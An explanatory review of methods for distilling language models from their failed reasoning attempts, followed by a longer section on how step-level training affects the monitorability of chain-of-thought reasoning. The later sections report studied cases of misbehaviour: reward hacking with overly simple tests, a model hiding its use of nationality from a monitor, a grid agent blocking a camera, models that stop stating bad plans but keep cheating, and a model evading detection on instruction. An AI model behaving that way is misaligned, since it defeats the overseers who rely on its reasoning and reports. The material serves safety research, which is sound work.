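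SCOPE's training problems included many that the student could already solve. Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested distillation on failures alone in *Correcting or Continuing?* (October 2026). They selected 1,034 problems from 8,000 candidates, all of which a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student solved at most 75% of the time, and trained on 904 of them. The main teacher was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that received only the problem and the student's text.

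The eight configurations in the main count differed in their training objective and in how much of the student they trained, from a small added module to all its parameters. Accuracy fell in all eight, and the five main configurations lost between 6.7 and 13.3 points on AIME 2024. The student's divergence from the teacher kept shrinking during training even so, so a falling distillation loss is not evidence that the student is solving more problems.

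The size of the decline is very uncertain because the test has only 30 problems. The untrained student scored 46.7%, 40.0% and 40.0% in three evaluations. Training with the same configuration but three different random seeds changed accuracy by −6.7, −20.0 and 0.0 points. When the team tested two of the trained models on AIME 2025, each solved one more problem than before training.

The paper relies instead on all eight configurations moving in the same direction. If each were equally likely to go up or down, this would happen with probability 0.0078. But the configurations share a small test, so their results are not independent. Two of the eight also didn't distill from a teacher's scores, since one used a sparse reward for right answers and the other imitated reference solutions. The team left out of the count a ninth configuration, which applied distillation after that imitation and only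 returned to the untrained model's accuracy.

Yang and colleagues checked that their training program worked by using it on the easier GSM8K problems. A 0.5-billion-parameter student improved from 43.6% to 48.2% on 1,319 test problems, a gain that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The paper concludes that distillation works when most of the student's text is correct and can reinforce errors when it is not. The control only partly supports this. The student in the control got more than half of the test problems wrong before training, so many of its training attempts must have been wrong too, and it still improved. The two experiments also differ in their models, problems and difficulty. Training the same Qwen3 student on an unselected set of problems from the same source would be a better comparison.

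### Giving the teacher a solution

One remedy is to give the teacher information that the student lacks. In *on-policy self-distillation*, the teacher is usually a copy of the student that also receives a correct solution. For attempt A, that solution shows that 81 pens are left, so the teacher can assign lower probability than the student does to the lines that follow the faulty subtraction.

Giving the teacher the correct answer can also produce a bad training signal. If the answer is 243, the teacher might assign 243 a high probability after "71×3=". Training on that prediction would teach the student to reach the right answer by writing a false equation, 71×3=243.

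*Learning from Repaired Reasoning* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of shortcut in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's answers to competition problems, written with and without access to a reference solution. Another language model then checked the correct answers for *borrowed conclusions*, which are results the model needed but took from the reference solution without deriving or verifying them.

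| Test | Problem only | With the solution | With the solution, excluding borrowed conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 71.7% | 99.2% | 75.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.5% | 98.3% | 73.3% |

Almost all of the apparent improvement disappears when answers that take their conclusions from the reference solution are not counted. One such answer includes the question of why a count should be 56, then justifies the number with "since the reference solution says this is the case".

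The judging model assessed each answer twice, and the team reviewed disagreements, but the percentages depend on what that model counts as a derivation. The test also had the informed model write its own solutions, whereas a distillation teacher only scores the student's. The test shows that a teacher's knowledge of an answer can hide a gap in its reasoning, but it doesn't measure how much borrowing a student learns from such a teacher.

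### Starting the loss at the first wrong sentence

A teacher with a complete solution also diverges from the student on correct steps, because its predictions favor the wording and approach of that solution. In *Beyond Imitation*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026) observed this with SDPO, a self-distillation method that shows the teacher a correct rollout and trains on every token of the student's attempt. On three science benchmarks, the average divergence per token was higher in the correct opening of the attempt than in the first wrong sentence, so the training signal was stronger where no correction was needed.

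Their method, ROSD, changes both what the teacher is given and which tokens count toward the loss. The model compares a failed attempt with the shortest correct attempt from the same group. It then writes a short explanation of what went wrong and how to fix it, and quotes the first wrong sentence. The teacher receives this explanation instead of the full solution, and the loss covers only the text from the quoted sentence onward. In attempt A, the loss would skip 12×8=96 but include the subtraction and the final multiplication. If the program can't find the quoted sentence in the attempt, the loss covers the whole attempt.

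The paper tests the two changes separately. The table gives average accuracy in percent over four science subjects and a tool-use task.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 69.9 | 72.0 | 52.7 |
| Full solution, all tokens (SDPO) | 67.0 | 72.5 | 50.3 |
| Full solution, from the first error | 67.6 | 70.5 | 51.0 |
| Explanation, all tokens | 69.7 | 72.3 | 52.3 |
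| Explanation, from the first error (ROSD) | 72.8 | 73.5 | 53.4 |

Starting at the first error added 1.1 to 3.1 points when the teacher had the explanation. When the teacher had the full solution, the same change added less than a point for two models and lowered the third model's score by two points. Choosing tokens this way seems to help mainly when the teacher has relevant advice about the error. ROSD also avoided the late collapse seen in several SDPO runs.

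ROSD needs no outside model or reference solution, but like GRPO, it provides no training signal when every attempt in a group fails. Zhao and colleagues also warn that the model's diagnosis may be less reliable on ambiguous or specialized problems.

### Repairing the error before distilling

Shen and colleagues' method, RC-OPD, can use attempts at problems the student has not solved. It starts with a repair much like InT's, except that an external model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, finds the error and writes the corrected step with the help of a reference solution. If the student's continuation still ends in a wrong answer, the external model looks for another error in the new text, for up to two rounds in the main version.

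Unlike in InT, the student doesn't imitate the repaired step. Training returns to the text that the student originally wrote and uses the diagnosis to inform the teacher. For the wrong step, the teacher receives an explanation of the error and the result that the step should reach. For the correct opening, it receives a short line of reasoning that leads from the problem to the corrected step. The discarded suffix doesn't count. For one repair, the loss is

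$$L = \frac{\sum_{t \in E} \ell_t + \lambda \sum_{t \in P} \ell_t}{|E| + \lambda |P|}$$

where $E$ contains the tokens of the wrong step, $P$ those of the opening, $\ell_t$ is a clipped form of forward KL and $\lambda$ is 0.1. In attempt A, the wrong subtraction counts fully, 12×8=96 counts at a tenth of the weight, and 71×3=213 doesn't count at all. In a long solution the opening can still matter a lot. If it has 1,000 tokens and the wrong step has 100, each part gets half of the total weight.

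If the repairs don't produce a right answer, RC-OPD uses a teacher that has the reference solution and trains on the whole original attempt. In a separate test on 100 failed attempts by an untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model, one repair led to a right answer in 51% of cases, two in 85% and three in 95%. These recoveries were partly due to the stronger external model. More rounds of repair didn't always improve training. Average accuracy after training was 41.9% with one round, 44.2% with two and 42.8% with three.

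The next table compares RC-OPD with other methods by average accuracy, in percent, on three competitions with 30 problems each.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0 | 60.3 | 61.7 |
| Teacher with the reference solution | 40.3 | 62.5 | 63.3 |
| ROSD | 41.7 | 63.1 | 64.4 |
| RC-OPD | 44.2 | 66.1 | 66.9 |

RC-OPD has the highest average at every model size. However, a collaborator supplied the ROSD scores, and only RC-OPD used the external model's diagnoses. With four answers per problem, a difference of 1.7 points equals six of 360 answers. For the smallest model, removing the test by continuation lowered the average to 40.6%, and removing the loss on the opening lowered it to 42.5%.

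Shen and colleagues also measured how training changed the student, and on this measure RC-OPD's clearest advantage was that it did less damage to correct reasoning. On the correct openings of failed attempts, it moved the student's probabilities 45% less from their original values than distillation with a reference solution did. At the wrong steps, it brought the student only 4% closer to a teacher that knew the diagnosis.

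### Scoring an attempt against a minimal edit

In *Edit, Don't Imitate*, published in October 2026, Ye and colleagues at Meta and several universities select tokens without asking a model to name the first error. They train models to solve geometry problems from diagrams. The teacher receives a written description of the diagram, a reference solution and the student's complete wrong attempt. It is instructed to correct all errors with a minimal edit, but it only scores the student's original tokens under those instructions.

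Because the teacher can see the whole attempt and expects to copy most of it, it gives most tokens a very high probability. For attempt A, the scores might look like this:

| Token | Student | Teacher | Log ratio | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 in 12×8=96 | 0.95 | 0.999 | −0.05 | no |
| 71 in 96−15=71 | 0.50 | 0.03 | +2.81 | yes |

Only tokens with a positive log ratio count, and these make up about 2% of the tokens in wrong attempts. In one example, a student mistook the longest side of a right triangle for one of the shorter sides. A teacher given only the diagram description disfavored 224 of the attempt's 515 tokens, many of them in correct passages. The minimal-edit teacher picked out a position in the phrase containing the mistake, but it can miss later repetitions of an error, as it did for some tokens in that attempt.

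If $M$ is the set of selected tokens, the corrective loss is

$$L_{\text{edit}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{t \in M} \big[\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x_{\text{edit}}, y_{<t})\big]$$

where $x_{\text{edit}}$ is the teacher's longer prompt. The teacher's term is a fixed number during the update, so only the gradient of the student's log-probability remains. Taken literally, the formula penalizes every selected token with the same coefficient, and the teacher affects only which tokens are in $M$. This makes it an ordinary penalty, limited to about 2% of a failed attempt.

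The same reading would explain why the selection is essential. When the team removed it or chose 2% of the tokens at random, the student's output became increasingly random and accuracy collapsed. Training also became unstable when the team removed the ordinary GRPO applied to correct attempts.

The scores below are for Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. Each score is the fraction of problems solved using only the diagram and the question.

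| Training | 2B, pass@1 | 2B, pass@8 | 8B, pass@1 | 8B, pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.321 | 0.540 | 0.491 | 0.718 |
| GRPO | 0.447 | 0.625 | 0.664 | 0.823 |
| Larger teacher, no extra information | 0.404 | 0.628 | 0.604 | 0.790 |
| Larger teacher with diagram description | 0.487 | 0.707 | 0.708 | 0.837 |
| Minimal edit, larger teacher | 0.554 | 0.794 | 0.699 | 0.899 |
| Minimal edit, copy of the student as teacher | 0.498 | 0.756 | 0.693 | 0.897 |

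For the 2-billion-parameter model, the minimal-edit method is clearly ahead on both pass@1 and pass@8. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the teacher with the diagram description is slightly ahead on pass@1, and the minimal-edit method is ahead on pass@8. With the 8-billion-parameter student, a copy of the student does almost as well as a teacher four times larger, which suggests that checking an attempt against a known solution doesn't require a much stronger model.

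The comparison with the diagram-description teacher doesn't isolate a single change, because the minimal-edit method adds a reference solution, editing instructions, token selection and GRPO on correct attempts. Without the reference solution, the smaller model's pass@1 fell from 0.554 to 0.471, below the 0.487 of the diagram-description teacher. The result also depended heavily on the weight of the corrective loss. The chosen weight was 0.01, and the other four gave between 0.366 and 0.442, all below GRPO alone.

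### Which tokens should count

The methods make different choices about the same wrong attempt.

| Method | Extra information for the teacher | Tokens that count in a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | None | All |
| SCOPE | None | All, with less weight on attempts the teacher finds improbable |
| SDPO | A correct rollout | All |
| ROSD | An explanation of the error | From the first wrong sentence to the end |
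| RC-OPD | Separate guidance for the wrong step and the opening | The wrong step, and the opening at a tenth of the weight |
| Minimal edit | The reference solution and the whole attempt | About 2%, those the teacher disfavors |

ROSD skips the correct opening of the student's attempt and trains on everything after the error, which could teach the student to recover from its mistakes. RC-OPD instead trains lightly on the opening and ignores the text after the wrong step. The minimal-edit method can select tokens anywhere in the attempt, but it depends on the teacher's probabilities being right for each token.

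None of these studies tests the three selections with the same student, teacher and guidance. ROSD comes closest by holding the explanation fixed, but it only compares training on the whole attempt with training on the part from the first error onward. The comparison between RC-OPD and ROSD varies the source and content of the guidance as well as the tokens, and Ye and colleagues tested neither method. A direct test would score the same failed attempts once with one informed teacher, then train one copy of the student on all the tokens, another on the wrong step alone, a third on everything from the wrong step onward, and a fourth on the disfavored tokens.

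The main comparisons also leave out InT, so it is unclear whether scoring a wrong step works better than supplying a replacement for it. The formulas in *ErrOPD* suggest that this depends on how often the student already writes the right step. A teacher's scores can quickly make that step more common if the student already writes it 30% of the time. But when the student almost never writes it, reverse KL does little to raise its probability, while supervised training on a written replacement raises it directly.

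RC-OPD offers the best evidence so far that distillation can work on failures. Its 1.7-billion-parameter student trained only on attempts with wrong answers and gained 9.2 points on average. *Correcting or Continuing?* reported that scores fell for a Qwen3 student of the same size, with a teacher that had no diagnosis of the error. But a wrong attempt can come from a problem that the student usually solves, so RC-OPD's training problems may have been easier. Nobody has yet run RC-OPD, ROSD or the minimal-edit method on the 904 problems where ordinary distillation failed.

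## What step-level training does to the honesty of written reasoning

Many language models write a *chain of thought*, a working text that comes before the answer. Developers use other programs, called *monitors*, to read this text for signs of misbehavior. Monitors can only use the text to find misbehavior if it mentions what actually influenced the answer. Early advocates of process supervision expected it to help with this, because it rewards reasoning that people have approved. Later research found that some kinds of training pressure on the chain of thought make it less informative.

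### The safety case for supervising steps

The first premise of *The spectrum* (2022), by the research organization Ought, is that people can judge steps even when they can't measure results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood each part and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. Likewise, nobody can wait 30 years to grade a forecast, but a person can check whether the forecaster found the relevant studies and discarded the weak ones.

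Step-level training requires dividing the task into short pieces that make sense on their own. Mathematics is unusually easy to divide, but even there Uesato and colleagues' annotators often disagreed about which solutions contained a mistake.

The second premise is that rewarding approved steps leaves less room for unwanted strategies. A capable system rewarded for a measured result can benefit from anything that raises the measurement, including tampering with the sensor. Training that never uses the result leaves no such measurement to tamper with, but the system can still benefit from exploiting whatever scores its steps, and policies have learned to do this.

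The third premise is that the reasoning stays readable. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) argued that process supervision directly trains a model to write reasoning that people endorse, whereas outcome supervision may reward a bad process. It also claimed a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method performed better. But the experiment only used scorers to choose among finished solutions to MATH problems. The model that wrote the solutions wasn't trained on the scores, so the result supports the claim about performance but doesn't test the one about readability. The drop in reasoning errors that Uesato and colleagues measured is more relevant, because their training changed what the model wrote.

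Ought's own description of MuZero, a program that plays board games, gives a reason to doubt the third premise. One of MuZero's three networks looks like a model of the game, but training adjusts all three together to increase reward, so this network need not represent the game in a way a person would recognize. Written steps could likewise drift from the meanings a person would recognize if training rewarded them for their effect on the final answer. Ought expected strong pressure to train this way, because training a whole system on one metric can almost always improve that metric.

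### How MONA limits what a step can gain

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) examines how step rewards interact with later rewards. An ordinary return includes later rewards, so a step can gain credit by making one of them easier to get, even if the person who approved the step didn't notice that effect. The policy therefore learns steps that look good and also set up a high score.

Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), removes the later rewards from the return:

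$$G_t = r_t^{I} + r_t^{A}$$

Here $r_t^I$ is the immediate reward for step $t$, and $r_t^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The policy can still learn to plan ahead, but only with plans whose value the overseer can see in advance.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. A judging model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. This rating counted a tenth as much as the reward for the code. If the judge gave 0.9 to both a thorough and an overly simple set of tests, and the code passed 60% of the thorough tests and all of the simple ones, the simple set would earn more total reward.

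| First step | Reward for the tests | Later reward for the code | Return, ordinary training | Return, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Overly simple tests | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 0.09 |

Ordinary training pushes the model toward the simple tests, while MONA gives it no reason to prefer them. The results followed this pattern over ten random seeds. Ordinary training earned more reward than MONA, but its code did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests. MONA produced better code, although both methods used the same step ratings.

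The second experiment is more relevant to honesty. A model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. By construction, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

After ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, though the monitor found almost nothing to penalize. Changing only the nationality in the applications sharply lowered the model's score, so nationality was still affecting its decisions. The model trained with MONA reached about the best score possible without using nationality, and the same change had little effect on its score.

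In one run, the team reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty by mistake and so rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinary model still used nationality without mentioning it, which suggests that the penalty didn't cause the omission. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended to avoid the subject before training. The reward for correct decisions was evidently enough to make the rewritten text carry information that it didn't state.

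In the third experiment, an agent on a small grid pushed a block into a hole while a camera monitored it. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera's view and collect the reward twice, but the MONA agent did not. Even approval with a lot of random noise could produce good behavior if the researchers adjusted how many steps ahead the agent optimized.

The language-model experiments had only two steps each, and the team designed them to make the problem appear. A further experiment with bidding agents was inconclusive because, under ordinary training, the agents tried ways to coordinate their bids but settled on the same honest bidding as under MONA.

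MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that hard-codes the expected outputs. And a model trained with it usually won't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, which is one reason Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems.

### Which step rewards fit the safety case

The overseer's approval must not depend on what actually happens after the step. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by having a frozen model finish each loan decision and using the result as the approval. Nationality began to influence the decisions again, because a summary earned more approval when it helped the frozen model decide correctly.

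Farquhar and colleagues point out that this condition excludes labels from sampled continuations, such as those in *Math-Shepherd*, because these labels depend entirely on what happens after the step. Many of the automatic step rewards used in mathematics are therefore a more detailed form of outcome supervision, and the safety argument doesn't cover them.

Human labels such as those in PRM800K can meet the condition, but training that sums step scores still credits earlier steps with later rewards. *PRO-CUA* comes closer to MONA because its scorer rates proposed actions without seeing their results.

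The difference may matter little for safety in problems like the pen problem, since comparing the answer with 243 leaves few opportunities for elaborate cheating. It matters more when checks are unreliable, which is also when people most need to judge the process.

### What a written step is evidence of

The main objection to the third premise is that the written steps may not be the computation that produces the answer. A model computes each token through many layers of internal activity, and the text records only the resulting tokens. A model that had already seen the answer 243 could write 12×8=96, 96−15=81 and 81×3=243 to justify it. A step scorer would give these lines full marks whether or not the model used them to reach the answer. Rewarding such lines makes them more common but doesn't make the answer depend on them.

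In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), researchers measured how informative the chain of thought is in practice. They define *monitorability* as how well a monitor can predict a property of a model's behavior, such as whether it used a hint. Their 13 evaluations work in three ways:

- Some change the situation, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning that the hint affected the answer.
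- Others use problems with only a few possible solution methods and check whether the monitor can identify the one the model used.
- The rest check whether the monitor can predict a measurable property of the output, such as cheating on a coding task.

In almost every setting, monitors did much better with the chain of thought than with only the model's actions and answers. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. When OpenAI compared models of similar ability, a smaller model that reasoned for longer was easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly. This fits the objection, because a larger network can do more of the reasoning between tokens.

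OpenAI gives two reasons why the chain of thought should be informative. Training doesn't punish the model for what it writes there, and it favors reasoning that helps reach a rewarded answer. Process supervision can weaken the first reason because it attaches rewards to the reasoning itself.

### Correct mathematics and good intentions

OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that penalizing a model for stating bad intentions in its chain of thought made it stop stating them, but it still cheated at a significant rate. Rewarding correct steps in a proof also trains the written reasoning, but those steps serve a different purpose from statements of intent.

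| | Correct steps in a visible solution | Good intentions in private reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge looks for | A false or unsupported line | A sign of a bad plan |
| What a penalty directly discourages | Writing the false line | Stating the plan |
| Result if only the text changes | A better solution | Less evidence of the same behavior |

A proof is useful if every line is sound, regardless of how the model found it. If training replaces 12×8=86 with 12×8=96, the reader has a better solution even if the model's internal computation is unchanged. But a statement of intention is useful only as evidence about the model, so the reader is worse off if training removes the statement but not the plan.

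In visible solutions, Uesato and colleagues found fewer false steps, and *DeepSeekMath-V2* rewarded proofs and honest assessments of their flaws. Both improved what readers receive, but neither result shows that the model's private reasoning became a better guide to its behavior. The study of penalized intentions also doesn't show that correcting arithmetic makes a model conceal its aims.

The distinction is less clear in models that do their mathematics in the chain of thought. A scorer for such a model may score every guess, doubt and abandoned approach as a step. If it gives a low score to "the answer is probably 243, so I'll work backwards", training could remove the sentence while the model continues to work backwards. Scorers trained on PRM800K seem especially prone to this, because their labels stop at the first mistake, so later corrections get no credit. It is plausible that training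 against a step scorer would make the remaining text less informative, but the benchmarks for these scorers test only whether they find errors.

### Rewarding only the answer

Hiding the reasoning from the grader removes the direct pressure on it, but the reward still changes the reasoning. If a model writes that it will cheat and the grader then detects the cheating in the code, GRPO makes both the code and the earlier statement less likely, because it applies a single advantage to the whole rollout.

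OpenAI lists this kind of indirect pressure and limits on reasoning length as possible causes of lower monitorability. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, adds that researchers have observed rewards on outputs changing the chain of thought. A likely reason is that the same parameters produce both the answer and the reasoning, so a habit learned in the answer can spread to the reasoning.

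Other evidence is more encouraging. OpenAI tracked monitorability during two of its large reinforcement learning runs and found that it rose early on and didn't fall materially afterwards, though two runs are a small sample.

A related study, described in The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, measured *controllability*, or how often a model follows an instruction about its chain of thought. For example, one task was to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in the reasoning. More than 13 models scored between 0.1% and 36.1%, most of them below 10%. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers reduced controllability more than tenfold. OpenAI considers low controllability a good sign, because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request is less likely to be able to disguise it.

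### Repaired and edited reasoning

Repairs and edits train the chain of thought directly, without a reward. If a replacement step relies on a reference solution that the policy won't have later, the policy can learn to present conclusions it did not derive as its own reasoning.

The studies of repair mainly measured whether answers were correct, and CausalOPD also measured whether each step was valid. Neither measure shows whether the steps determined the answer. A commenter on Redwood's review suggests that supervised fine-tuning on reasoning could also teach a model that its reasoning should look presentable, which might discourage it from mentioning misaligned aims. The commenter was unsure how much this matters. Repaired texts may carry less of this risk than full rewrites, because most of the words are the policy's own.

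Edit-based training raises a more specific conflict over whether models should follow instructions about their reasoning. Yakovleva and colleagues want them to, and suggest using such instructions to make models write out steps they would otherwise compress, to block known shortcuts, or to make the text easier to audit. Open reasoning models followed fewer than 25% of the instructions in the team's benchmark. Yakovleva and colleagues treat this as a defect to correct, while OpenAI considers a similar failure in its controllability tests reassuring.

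A model that writes out its assumptions on request is easier to check, but the same skill could help it leave something out when told to. Offline edits also increased compliance with kinds of instruction that weren't in the training data, so the control they teach is fairly general. Yakovleva and colleagues report compliance and answer accuracy, which don't measure whether the edited model still mentions what influenced its answers.

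Researchers could test this with the evaluations that add a hint. They could train a separate copy of one model on each of repairs, edits, full rewrites and answer rewards, then give every copy a misleading hint and compare how often its reasoning shows that it used the hint. OpenAI has released datasets and code from its monitorability research that could be used for part of this work.

### When graders accidentally see the reasoning

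Developers have sometimes trained on the chain of thought by mistake. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI found that some of its language-model graders had been able to read the reasoning of recent models during reinforcement learning. OpenAI discovered this after building a system to detect such exposure and scanning earlier training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of rollouts. Redwood also reports that Anthropic's Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had their reasoning exposed in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes.

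OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have had a substantial effect. Seeing the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to the graders' scores, and monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found no effect on monitorability. In separate experiments that deliberately put pressure on the reasoning, the properties OpenAI examined didn't change. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models.

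Redwood read an early draft and mostly agreed. Its reviewer estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about rare statements. Two graders with slightly different prompts might disagree on 3% of rollouts, and the comparison would then miss an effect on 1% of them.

The review gives a hypothetical case in which the model mentions power-seeking aims in 0.1% of the affected rollouts and the grader penalizes it only in those rollouts. The penalty would then apply to 15 rollouts in every million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) If the whole run had ten trillion tokens, as the reviewer guesses it might, the penalized rollouts would contain about 150 million tokens. This could be enough to teach the model not to mention such aims while leaving its average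 monitorability unchanged.

The reviewer puts the probability that the training suppressed such statements at perhaps 3%. He also warns against focusing only on accidental grading, because output rewards and fine-tuning new models on text from older ones could well have larger effects.

Developers can also read the reasoning without rewarding it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitors examine the available reasoning along with actions and internal activity. If staff can't rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the work being monitored. The post also describes better reward models for discouraging unsafe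 behavior but doesn't specify whether those models read the reasoning.

### Reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reported that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. The system card calls the drop in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The earlier results on monitorability and controllability therefore may not hold for newer models.

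OpenAI doesn't give a cause, so the decline isn't evidence that graders saw Astra's reasoning or that step-level rewards changed it. Astra's architecture may also be a factor. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that can repeat internal computation before writing a token. The experts it cited mainly worried that other companies would take the technique further, and they didn't necessarily think it had made Astra's reasoning harder to monitor.

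Astra's lower monitorability also doesn't mean that it misbehaves more. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as Sol. If a model rarely misbehaves, less misbehavior will appear in its reasoning. But a low number of flags is weaker evidence of good behavior if the model's reasoning also shows less of the misbehavior that does occur.

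OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it evaluates monitorability both during training and before deployment. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, an outside group, Apollo Research, will spend four months assessing, among other things, whether training gave OpenAI's models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions and whether their reasoning would reveal it. Apollo plans to publish a report on training incentives. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavorable.
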